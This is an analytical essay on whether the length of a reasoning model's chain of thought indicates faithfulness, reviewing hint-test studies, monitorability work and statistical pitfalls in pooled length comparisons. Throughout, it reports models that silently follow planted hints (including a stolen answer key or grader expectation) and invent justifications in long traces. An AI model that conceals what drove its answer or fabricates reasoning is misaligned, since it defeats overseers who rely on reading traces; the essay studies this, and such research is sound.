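# Trace length as a signal of faithfulness in reasoning models

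## What the length of a reasoning trace could be evidence of

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a stretch of text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. The length of a trace is the number of tokens in it. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and they are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. OpenAI's o1 started this line of models, and DeepSeek's R1 followed. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) points out that R1's traces often run for pages even on simple problems.

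In tests that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025, reasoning traces that left out a decisive hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it. This runs against readers' tendency to take a long, detailed trace as a sign that the model deliberated and disclosed what influenced its answer. Weighing this or any other result about length requires first specifying what length is meant to be evidence of. There are at least four candidate properties, and a trace can have any one of them without the others.

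### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one and appends it. It writes the final answer the same way, so every token of the trace is available to it when it answers. But it can also answer directly from the prompt and make little use of the trace.

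Some tasks are hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which passes information up through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. They add that other relevant reasoning may not appear in it.

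Training shapes the trace only indirectly. In the usual procedure described by Kambhampati and colleagues, the model writes a trace and an answer, a checker grades the answer, and training makes sequences that end in right answers more likely. The model typically gets no reward for stating in the trace what influenced it. But training may lengthen traces by accident. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that R1's training gave the model an incentive to write more tokens by spreading the final reward evenly over all the tokens of a response. On their account, the growth in trace length that DeepSeek presented as learning to reason is partly an artefact of how the training assigned credit.

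Most users never see the trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the raw tokens of their main products and typically show a summary instead. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) separates the trace from the "reasoning representation", the form in which a user sees it. The length of the reasoning visible to users of these products is therefore usually the length of the summary.

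### Why a long trace looks like care

The intuition that trace length is informative comes from human behaviour. People usually take longer over questions they find harder, and a longer written justification gives others more to check. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes a research programme that relies on the first analogy, using token counts in place of human response times, and warns that the tokens may instead reflect conventions of style. According to *Beyond Semantics* (2025), earlier work on reasoning models often interpreted longer traces as models "thinking harder".

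Experiments on readers give this habit partial support. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 participants explanations of three lengths and asked how likely the model's answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was. The texts explained answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o had already given, so the result applies to reasoning traces only by analogy.

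A later experiment, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), found that showing reasoning increased agreement with the AI, but the length of the reasoning made no measurable difference. Participants held a relevant fact that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. The claim that readers reward longer reasoning is therefore weaker than the claim that they reward seeing any reasoning.

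Readers also excuse missing steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed chains of reasoning and found that omitting a step left their agreement and trust largely unchanged, because they assumed the step was too obvious to mention. Readers may therefore trust a trace even when it leaves out the step that decided the answer.

### Four properties that come apart

A long trace might indicate that the trace discloses what influenced the answer, that the answer depends on the trace, that the problem was hard, or that the answer is right. In the invented example below, a model answers questions about prime numbers, and a note in the prompt reports a professor's opinion. The note changed the answer in every row. Without a trace, the answer would be different only in the second row, where the model would have answered "no".

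| Question | Professor's opinion | Trace | Answer | Only property present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 91 prime? | Yes | Defers openly to the professor | Yes | Disclosure |
| Is 91 prime? | Yes | Tries 2, 3 and 5, forgets 7, concludes that 91 is prime; no word of the professor | Yes | Dependence |
| Is 1,000,009 prime? | Yes | Tries some divisors and gives up; no word of the professor | Yes | Difficulty |
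| Is 91 prime? | No | Claims, wrongly, that 3 divides 91; no word of the professor | No | Correctness |

(91 is 7 × 13. The smallest factor of 1,000,009 is 293, so someone testing primes in order would try 61 before finding one that works.) Any of these traces could be twenty tokens long or two thousand. The first could describe the professor's credentials at length, and the third could list sixty failed divisions.

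In real data, too, the quality of a trace is only loosely related to the correctness of its answer. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much each step of a trace draws on earlier text that the stated logic does not call for. Across mathematical and multi-hop tasks, this measure was only weakly or inconsistently associated with whether the answer was right. They also warn against equating brevity with efficiency, since a short trace can rely heavily on a step that leads nowhere, while a longer one can contain a side remark that affects nothing.

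### Faithfulness in two senses, and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. Researchers use the one word for two different things.

The first is disclosure, meaning that the trace names an influence that changed the answer. Failure to name it is omission. The standard way to measure disclosure is the hint test, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe a typical version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with an added sentence in which a Stanford professor endorses a different option, picked at random. They count a case as influenced if the model switches to the professor's option. They keep only these cases, and a second language model judges whether each trace discloses the hint. The rules vary between studies. In *Analysing Chain of Thought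 Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) also count a trace as an omission if it mentions the hint but doesn't acknowledge it as a reason for the answer.

The second sense is causal dependence, meaning that the answer would change if someone shortened, altered or removed the trace. Experimenters test this by truncating the trace or inserting errors in it and checking whether the answer changes. *CASE* (2026) gives the strictest version, in which a model is faithful only if the prompt affects the answer solely through the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from the same account and show that its parts are logically independent. A trace can contain enough information to predict the answer without causing it, and an answer can depend on a trace that omits something important in the prompt.

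Lewis-Lim and colleagues found both mismatches in practice. They studied eight open-weight models, measuring the probability of each model's final answer after every step of its trace. In some small models trained on R1's outputs, traces that never acknowledged the hint still moved the model towards the hinted answer. In models that had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning, the hinted answer was already probable before the trace began and stayed so, even where the trace credited the hint. The evidence covers only multiple-choice questions and models of at most 32 billion parameters, but one clear case in each direction is enough to show that neither sense implies the other.

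Zaman and Srivastava go further and argue that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. Part of this dispute is over what "faithful" means. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) treats "mention" and "dependence" as separate constructs, and on that reading, a study of one is not evidence about the other. Saying which is meant each time would avoid the confusion.

A third notion, monitorability, is how well an outside reader can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from the trace, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, present two case studies that separate it from faithfulness. In the first, a model analysed code for security flaws. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw,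 the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is some evidence that the step stated in the trace corresponded to something in the model's computation. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, graded the analyses exactly right only 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time.

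In the second case, by contrast, a monitor identified all 22 answers that an authority's opinion had swayed. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the result is not evidence about the traces. Both samples are small, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger monitors may do better. This implies that a longer trace can help readers by giving them more to check, but can also make the important sentence harder to find.

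### The test: a ratio of two probabilities

Suppose a reader knows that a hint changed the answer, wants to know whether the trace discloses it, and sees only that the trace is long. Length is evidence on this question only so far as P(long | discloses), the share of disclosing traces that are long, differs from P(long | omits), the share of omitting traces that are long. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the size of the update:

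P(discloses | long) / P(omits | long) = [P(long | discloses) / P(long | omits)] × [P(discloses) / P(omits)]

The bracketed term next to the equals sign is the likelihood ratio. A long trace is evidence for disclosure if the ratio is above 1 and for omission if it is below 1. If the ratio equals 1, length is not evidence for either.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 1,000 influenced cases, 300 disclose the hint and 700 omit it, so the prior odds of disclosure are 3 to 7. A trace counts as long if it exceeds 2,000 tokens. Suppose that 40% of the disclosing traces and 60% of the omitting ones are long. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, and the posterior odds are 2 to 7. Learning that a trace is long therefore lowers the probability that it discloses the hint from 30% to about 22%, which matches the count of 120 disclosing traces among the 540 long ones. If the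 two percentages were swapped, the probability would rise to about 39%, and omission would still be more likely than disclosure.

It is hard to predict whether the ratio should be above or below 1. A longer trace has more places where the hint could be mentioned. But a trace that acknowledges using the hint can end there, while one that reaches the hinted answer without mentioning the hint needs tokens for some other argument. Average lengths don't show which way the ratio falls either, because a few very long traces can pull one average far above the other while the shares of traces above any ordinary cut-off stay nearly equal.

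Each of the other three properties needs its own ratio, based on its own data. A long trace could make it more probable that the problem was hard and less probable that the answer is right, without changing the probability of disclosure.

### Across problems and within one problem

The ratio also depends on which traces go into the comparison. An across-problem comparison pools traces from many questions. A within-problem comparison takes several attempts by one model at the same question, which holds the difficulty fixed. The two can give opposite answers from the same data, as a second set of invented numbers shows. Take 100 influenced attempts at each of two problems:

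| Problem | Attempts that disclose | Their mean length | Attempts that omit | Their mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 320 tokens | 20 | 250 tokens |
| Hard | 20 | 3,200 tokens | 80 | 2,900 tokens |
| Both together | 100 | 896 tokens | 100 | 2,370 tokens |

Within each problem, the disclosing traces are longer than the omitting ones. When the problems are pooled, the disclosing traces are well under half as long, because the hard problem produces both long traces and frequent omission. Difficulty is an obvious possible explanation whenever a pooled comparison finds a link with length, but it is an unreliable one. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that length tracks a problem's complexity only when the problem resembles the training data.

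Pooling models can obscure a pattern in the same way. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 16 models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. They flagged pairs on which a model's answers were inconsistent and leaned systematically towards "yes" or towards "no". Across all models pooled, the correlation between response length and a flag was 0.009. Within individual models, it was positive in 12 of the 16 and reached 0.31 in two. Arcuschin and colleagues regard all of these correlations as weak and conclude that length does not predict this kind of unfaithfulness. That is fair for most of the models, but the two exceptions are not visible in the pooled figure.

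The right comparison depends on the use. The pooled figure applies when someone has a single trace and cannot judge how hard its problem is, provided the problem comes from a similar mix. Someone choosing between two attempts at the same question needs the within-problem figure. A developer cannot learn from either figure what would happen if the model wrote more, since attempts that happen to run long may differ in other ways from attempts that somebody has made longer. Finding out requires an experiment that changes the length on purpose.

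## Hint tests: the finding that traces omitting the hint were longer

The hint test is older than reasoning models. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the options in worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). This pattern changed models' answers to new questions, but their written explanations didn't mention it. Chen and colleagues applied the method to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds on 12 open-weight models and described the procedure in detail.

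### The procedure

Young followed the usual procedure of asking each question without a hint and then with one. If the answer changed to the hinted option, a judge assessed the trace. Young used 300 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong options at random and used it for all six hints. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the trace relied on the hint or merely mentioned it. The disclosure rate is the share of influenced cases in which the judge finds that the trace discloses the hint.

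| Hint | What changes in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Professor | A Stanford professor, an expert in the subject, favours the option |
| Consistency | The model supposedly chose the option in an earlier conversation |
| Visual pattern | The options appear in a new order, with the hinted one at (A) |
| Metadata | A tag styled as part of the dataset gives the option as the answer |
| Grader | An automated grader supposedly expects the option |
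| Unethical information | Someone supposedly took the option from the answer key without permission |

The judging step can distort a comparison of lengths. Young also ran a panel of three other judges, which saw only the first 4,000 characters of a trace, or very roughly 1,000 tokens. Such a judge will miss a hint that first appears late in a long trace, and this alone would make traces that omit the hint look longer.

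### What Chen and colleagues found

This account of Chen and colleagues' results comes second-hand from Young. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that disclosed it. Young doesn't report how much longer, so readers can't tell from this account how much a long trace should lower their confidence that the model disclosed the hint.

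The finding counts against the idea that models leave out the hint merely to save words. Mentioning the hint adds a sentence, yet the traces that omitted it were longer. But this holds only for averages pooled across questions. The traces that omitted the hint could still be shorter on every individual question, as in the invented example above of an easy and a hard problem.

It is also unclear how far the finding generalises. Young's own data on 12 models show no consistent relationship between length and disclosure. A comparison between types of model shows the opposite association. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a professor hint 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. R1's responses to that hint were also about twice as long, with a median of 3,394 characters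 against 1,619. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't show that writing more caused the disclosure.

Which traces count as omitting the hint also depends heavily on the test. When Young ran R1, it disclosed the hint in 74.8% of influenced cases rather than 39%. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge with a broader notion of acknowledgment. A second classifier, which accepted any trace containing certain phrases and sent only the rest to the panel, gave a disclosure rate of 94.8% for R1. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched responses from the same 12 models for keywords. Of 10,506 answers that matched the hint's wrong option, only 11.8% had no keyword in either the trace or the visible answer. Omitting traces therefore make up anywhere from 5% to 61% of R1's influenced cases, depending on the test,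 and there is no reason to expect such different groups to have the same average length.

### Harder questions

One explanation is that the traces that omitted the hint were longer because they tended to come from harder questions. A model writes more on a hard question, and the hint may be only one of many factors it considers, so it is less likely to mention the hint.

Hard questions could also produce false omissions. A model unsure of its answer may change it between two runs for reasons unrelated to the hint. If it switches at random to one of the other three options, it picks the hinted one a third of the time. The test then counts the answer as influenced by the hint and the trace as omitting that influence, even though the hint had no effect. Experimenters can estimate how often this happens by counting switches to wrong options that the hint didn't name.

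The direct test is to ask a model the same hinted question many times, keep the traces where the hint influenced the answer, and compare the lengths of those that disclose the hint with those that omit it. If difficulty is the whole explanation, the gap in length should disappear. Another test, which takes less compute, uses the traces from the same questions without hints. If difficulty is responsible, the questions on which the model later omits the hint should already have longer traces.

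Either test should also hold the type of hint fixed. Chua and Evans report that R1's median response was 3,394 characters long with the professor hint, 2,251 with misleading worked examples and 675 when the user asked "Are you sure?". In Young's data, the disclosure rate also varied by hint, from 35.5% for consistency hints to 79.4% for unethical information. Pooling the hints could therefore create or hide a link between length and omission, even if every question were equally hard.

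I know of no direct test of the difficulty explanation.

Liu and colleagues found that the more an answer drew on steps outside its stated logic, the lower the model's certainty in it tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.88 across datasets and models. This indirectly supports the difficulty explanation if uncertainty is a sign of a hard question. But they measured which steps the answer drew on, not whether the trace disclosed a hint.

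### Arguing for an unlikely answer

A second possibility is that leaving out the hint takes more words, because a trace that doesn't cite the professor has to justify the same wrong answer some other way, and good arguments for wrong answers are hard to find.

If this explanation is right, traces that omit the hint should get longer as the hinted option gets less plausible, while traces that disclose it should change much less. An experimenter could test this by asking the same question with hints towards the right answer, a tempting wrong answer and an absurd one. If difficulty alone were responsible for the longer traces, plausibility should matter little.

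Arcuschin and colleagues describe similar cases, though without hints. On some questions, one version of a model declined to answer for lack of information. Another version, with a budget of 64,000 tokens, wrote a longer trace and invented reasons for answering yes or no. These cases show that a model can fill a long trace with made-up support, but they don't show that this is why the traces that omitted the hint were longer in Chen and colleagues' tests.

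### Many small nudges

The hint might instead bias many sentences slightly, so that no single step shows its influence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* by moving parts of hinted traces into prompts without the hint.

They took a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs and asked it each MMLU question 100 times with a hint from a professor towards a wrong answer and 100 times without the hint. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked by hand one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut this trace after its first sentence, appended the fragment to the question, now without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this for every later sentence in the trace.

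An earlier forum post on the experiment, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, explains the measurement with a hypothetical example. The model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time when it starts from the plain question, and 30% of the time when it starts from the first eight sentences of a 30-sentence hinted trace. Those eight sentences raise the rate by 20 percentage points, even though the model continuing them never saw the hint.

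Macar and colleagues found that the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the trace rather than jumping at one sentence. The word "Wait", which often marks a model rechecking its work, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. They also report that a simple classifier using only word frequencies distinguished hinted from unhinted traces with 65–75% accuracy. But in informal tests, stronger models that could answer the questions themselves often agreed with the flawed reasoning.

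Nudging could explain the extra length because small nudges take many sentences to add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hinted answer starts at 10% and each sentence multiplies its odds by 1.1. Its probability is about 22% after 10 sentences and 66% after 30. A hint test keeps only the traces that end at the hinted answer, so among traces that never mention the hint, it would select long ones. But less backtracking should make traces shorter, and the experiment doesn't show which effect is larger. All 40 traces omitted the hint, so there were none that mentioned it for comparison.

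In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava obtained a related result with whole traces. They took traces that were written under the professor hint but didn't mention it, and placed them after the question without the hint. In three small models, this raised the probability of the hinted answer on every dataset they tried. Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original, unhinted trace often had an effect of similar size, so the hint also affected the answer without changing the trace. With metadata hints, the hinted traces of one reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, made the hinted answer less likely.

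Neither experiment fully separates nudging from arguing for an unlikely answer. A model that had settled on the hinted answer at the start could also write a trace that gradually persuades an unhinted model. Macar and colleagues favour nudging partly because hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. That is weak support, because the failures are not much evidence of how the successful hints work. The rate also depends on the hint's wording. In Young's tests, hints changed R1's answer 41.2% of the time on average.

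A better test is to leave the hint in place and ask for an answer before the trace begins. If the hinted answer is already likely, the trace serves to justify it. If it becomes likely only during the trace, nudging is the better description. In the results of Lewis-Lim and colleagues described above, the gradual pattern appeared in some small models trained on R1's outputs, like the one in *Thought Branches*. The early pattern appeared in models that were themselves trained with reinforcement learning, like R1, so the nudging result may not apply to the models Chen and colleagues tested.

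### Incompleteness and repeated sampling

Whatever explains the longer traces, some researchers object to calling these omissions unfaithful, since the model may not be concealing anything. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum essay, points out that people also leave out many of the factors behind their decisions, including some they aren't aware of. The post on nudged reasoning argues that traces mostly contain what helps a model reach a right answer, and that mentioning a hint rarely helps.

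Zaman and Srivastava turn the objection into a measurement. If a trace is an incomplete summary, they argue, then other traces for the same question should sometimes include the hint. They sampled 128 responses to each hinted question and kept the n responses that gave the hinted answer, of which c disclosed the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k traces drawn from those n discloses it, averaged over questions:

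faithful@k = average of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 4 of a question's 40 hinted answers disclose the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 88%. Faithful@16 can therefore be high even when nine in ten traces omit the hint.

With the professor hint, disclosure came close to 90% at k = 16 in the small model gemma-3-4b-it, but rose less in two small Llama models and stayed below 50%. Repeated sampling barely changed these models' disclosure of the two other hints, which were the metadata tag and a hint that used black squares to mark the right option in worked examples and the hinted option in the question. In Qwen-3-32B, however, disclosure rose for all three hints, though most for the professor hint.

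Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. They argue that faithful@k does not merely pick out lucky traces, because luck would produce similar growth for every hint. Their own data undercut this argument, since different base rates of disclosure are enough to make one hint's curve steep and another's nearly flat. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, gemma-3-4b-it disclosed the professor hint in 246 of 1,427 influenced cases and the metadata hint in 10 of 2,282, with one trace per question. If every trace disclosed the hint independently at those rates, the chance of at least one disclosure in 16 traces would be about 95% for the professor hint and 7% for the metadata hint.

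The judge is also unreliable. When it was compared with human labels on 100 cases, only 36% of the cases it marked as disclosing were real disclosures, and it found only 31% of the real disclosures. It wrongly marked about 11% of omitting traces as disclosing. If it made such errors independently on every trace, it would mark at least one of 16 omitting traces as disclosing about 85% of the time. The curves for the metadata and black-square hints are flat, so it can't have erred this often on them, but errors could still account for part of the rise with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other analyses using only traces with no hint words, but this doesn't address false disclosures in faithful@k.

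They also attribute much of the omission to tight token limits, but faithful@k varies the number of traces, not their length. They decided not to allow longer traces because a model may stop early anyway, and not to force them because this may put the model in conditions it wasn't trained for. If tight limits were the main reason for omission, Chen and colleagues should have found that traces omitting the hint were shorter, but they found that those traces were longer.

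## Twelve open-weight models: almost no difference in length

The trace lengths in Young's tests of 12 open-weight models don't reproduce the pattern that Chen and colleagues reported. The models come from nine developers and range from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Young ran each model on 498 questions with each of six hints, for a total of 35,856 hinted responses.

The length analysis is in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, which covers 10,506 influenced cases. Young writes there that a case counts as influenced if the answer matches the hinted option, a looser rule than the one in *Lie to Me*. But the two papers' counts for each hint differ by less than 1%, so both probably required the model to switch to the hinted option.

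### Which groups the tests compared

For each influenced case, Young searched the trace and the visible answer separately for keywords tied to the hint. This gives four groups:

| Keyword in the trace | Keyword in the answer | Cases | Share | Median trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% | 4,832 tokens |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% | 4,276 tokens |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% | Not reported |
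| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% | 4,348 tokens |

Young tested whether models write more when they mention the hint in the trace but leave it out of the answer, and found no practically meaningful link. Both significance tests behind this conclusion compare the first two rows of the table. The trace mentions the hint in both rows, so the tests are about omission from the answer, while Chen and colleagues' finding is about omission from the trace.

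A model can also leave the hint out of its answer simply because it followed instructions. The system prompt told every model to think step by step and then give its final answer as a single letter, so a model that obeyed could not mention the hint in its answer. On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash argued for option A in its trace, noted that the answer key gave C, decided to go with C, and then answered "C". GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its 819 influenced traces and in none of its answers. The first two rows therefore differ partly in how often models ignored the instruction and explained their answers.

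The comparison that bears on the 2025 finding is between the last row and the first two. There is no published test of it, only the medians. The joint median of the 9,222 traces that mention the hint must lie between 4,276 and 4,832 tokens. The median of the 1,236 traces in the last row is 4,348, so by this measure the omitting traces are at most 72 tokens longer and may be up to 484 tokens shorter. (The 48 cases in the third row also have omitting traces, but they are too few to matter.)

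This is evidence against a large difference in typical length. The means could still differ, because a median ignores how long the longest traces are. The missing test would be easy to run, since Young has released the model outputs. If the cases were independent, samples of this size would be enough to detect a difference even if omitting traces were longer in only 52% of random pairs. The same questions recur across models and hints, so the cases aren't fully independent and the real threshold would be somewhat higher.

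### From r = 0.064 to a single trace

For the first two rows, Young reports a rank-biserial correlation of 0.064. To compute this number, one pairs every trace in one group with every trace in the other. The correlation r is the share of pairs in which the first group's trace is longer, minus the share in which it is shorter. The two shares add up to 1 if ties count half to each side, so the first share is

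(1 + r) / 2 = (1 + 0.064) / 2 = 0.532

The median trace is longer when the answer also mentions the hint. If one trace is picked at random from each group, guessing that the longer one has the answer that mentions the hint would be right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. For comparison, a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman in about 92% of pairs.

The difference is nevertheless highly statistically significant (p = 0.0000024). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups had the same distribution of lengths. With thousands of traces in each group, even a tiny difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The low p-value therefore means that a difference probably exists, but not that it is big enough to use.

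The usefulness of a difference between averages depends on how widely the values vary. In a made-up example, two groups of traces average 4,300 and 4,800 tokens. If every trace is within 100 tokens of its group's average, length is enough to identify a trace's group. If the traces in both groups range from 500 to 16,000 tokens, and nearly every length is about equally common in both, length is almost no help in telling the groups apart.

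If the logarithms of the lengths follow two bell curves of equal width, a pairwise probability of 53.2% means that about 52% of one group and 48% of the other exceed the midpoint between the curves. The likelihood ratio for a long trace is then about 1.1. Among the cases in the first two rows, 37% have the hint in the answer. By the odds formula from the first section, learning that a trace is long would raise this to 39%.

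Even this small difference may come from pooling the models. Young also took each model's median length in the two groups and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences. The test ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks separately for each direction. For the ten models with at least ten cases in both groups, the sums were 27 and 28, the most even split possible. But ten models give the test little power, and it weights every model equally, whether the model has a dozen cases in a group or several hundred.

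### Chance mentions

The keyword search could miss longer traces that omit the hint, because some of the keywords are ordinary words that turn up in reasoning about a question's content. They include "source" for the metadata hint, "evaluation" for the grader hint, and "consistent" for the consistency hint. The keywords for the visual pattern are "pattern" and "sequence", which a model might use in answering any question about genetics.

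The longer the trace, the likelier such an accident. If a keyword appears by chance with probability p in each stretch of 1,000 tokens, independently of the other stretches, the chance of at least one appearance in n thousand tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, a trace that never acknowledges the hint would have a 7% chance of being counted as mentioning it at 1,500 tokens and a 26% chance at 6,000. The group counted as omitting the hint would therefore lose a larger share of its long traces than of its short ones.

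The visual-pattern hint suggests that p can be much higher than 0.05. The hint reorders the options without adding text to the prompt, so a model that sees only the new order cannot tell that it was changed. Yet only about 38% of the 186 influenced cases count as unacknowledged. In the other 62%, the trace or the answer contained "pattern" or "sequence", presumably by accident in nearly every case. If those traces were about 4,400 tokens long, p would be roughly 0.2.

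The effect on average length can be large. Suppose 1,000 traces omit the hint, half of them 1,500 tokens long and half 6,000, for a mean of 3,750. At p = 0.05, the search wrongly removes 37 of the short traces and 132 of the long ones, which lowers the mean to about 3,490. At p = 0.2, it removes 142 and 369, and the mean falls to about 2,710. This could hide a real difference of several hundred tokens. The problem varies by hint, since "unauthorized" and "stolen" should rarely occur by chance.

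Young calls keyword matching conservative because it can miss a hint that the model paraphrases. But it can also overcount, as the visual-pattern cases show. To limit false matches, Young checked a longer list of phrases, used for another classifier, against responses to the unhinted questions. Running the short keyword lists on those same unhinted traces would give the rate of accidental matches for each hint at each length, which could be used to correct the results.

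The visual pattern also gives a rough estimate of how many switches to the hinted option are accidental. The 186 influenced cases are about 3% of the 5,976 runs with that hint. If none of those switches were due to the new order, and other prompts disturb the models equally, each of the five other hints would have about as many accidental switches, which would be over a quarter of the 652 influenced cases for the consistency hint. Accidental switches are most likely on hard questions, so they would tend to make the traces in the omitting group longer, which would work against the bias from keywords.

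### Mixed models and hints

The four groups contain different mixtures of models. Seed-1.6-Flash writes some of the shortest traces, and according to Young, they contain a hint keyword in only 59.5% of influenced cases. It therefore supplies about a fifth of the traces that omit the hint (about 257 of 1,284), although it has only 6% of all influenced cases. Qwen3.5-27B writes some of the longest traces and mentions the hint in 99.3% of them, so it supplies about 14% of the traces that mention the hint and almost none of those that omit it.

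Both models make the traces that omit the hint look shorter in the pooled figures, even if each model writes more when it omits the hint. Other models could have the opposite effect.

The hints are also unevenly spread across the rows. About 17% of cases with the unethical-information hint have no keyword in either the trace or the answer, and because that hint was so effective, these cases make up more than two fifths of the last row. Only 2.4% of cases with the professor hint are in that row. Comparing the last row with the others therefore partly compares different hints. A better analysis would compare lengths within each combination of model and hint and then average the results.

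*Lie to Me* lists a comparison of disclosing and omitting traces among its measures, but the lengths it reports are medians for whole models. The three models with the shortest traces and the three with the longest are:

| Model | Median trace length | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Disclosure, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 tokens | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 951 tokens | 84.9% | 94.7% |
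| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 tokens | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,888 tokens | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 tokens | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 tokens | 56.9% | 80.2% |

Young sees no consistent relationship between trace length and disclosure. In the table, GPT-OSS-120B and Seed-1.6-Flash write traces of almost equal length, yet one discloses the hint about twice as often. Trace length is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model that discloses its hints. But twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate link, because a rank correlation across twelve points has to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

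These medians can't describe the same traces as the earlier ones. If no model's median exceeds 3,818 tokens, at least half of all the traces are no longer than that, but every median reported in the first table is above 4,200. One possible reason is that the whole-model figures include responses that the hint didn't change. Hints presumably change answers more often on hard questions, so the influenced cases would have longer traces. This would fit the view that difficulty affects both trace length and the outcome of a hint test.

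### Cut-off traces and missing lengths

About 6.5% of the influenced cases hit an output limit, typically 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. For Step-3.5-Flash, the share was 27%. Such a limit hardly affects the median length, since a trace above the median stays above it when cut short. But it does lower the mean, where a few very long omitting traces would show up.

The limit can also put a case in the wrong group. If the response stops before the answer is complete, any mention of the hint in the missing part is lost. Young reports that 65.6% of the capped cases have a keyword only in the trace, against 47.4% of the others, and estimates that this shifts the overall share by at most about 3 percentage points. The limit could also cut off a late mention in the trace, so that a long disclosing trace would count as an omitting one.

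Some trace lengths also appear to be missing from the published figures. The first two groups form 3,402 × 5,820, or about 19.8 million, pairs. With r = 0.064, the trace from the group with generally shorter traces should be the longer of the two in about 9.3 million pairs. Young reports 7.1 million, which fits a total of about 15.2 million pairs. The shares of 65.6% and 47.4% don't fit the full data either. With 6.5% of cases capped, their weighted average is about 49%, but the table gives 55.4%. Both discrepancies disappear if roughly 1,360 of the cases with a keyword only in the trace have no recorded length. The median of 4,276 tokens would then cover only about three quarters of its group, and it could change if the missing traces were unusually long or short.

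### Judges that disagree

A length comparison also depends on the method used to identify traces that omit the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, another paper by Young from the same month, applies three classifiers to 10,276 influenced cases from these tests, leaving out the visual pattern. The phrase search alone finds disclosure in 74.4% of them, the search followed by the panel in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7%.

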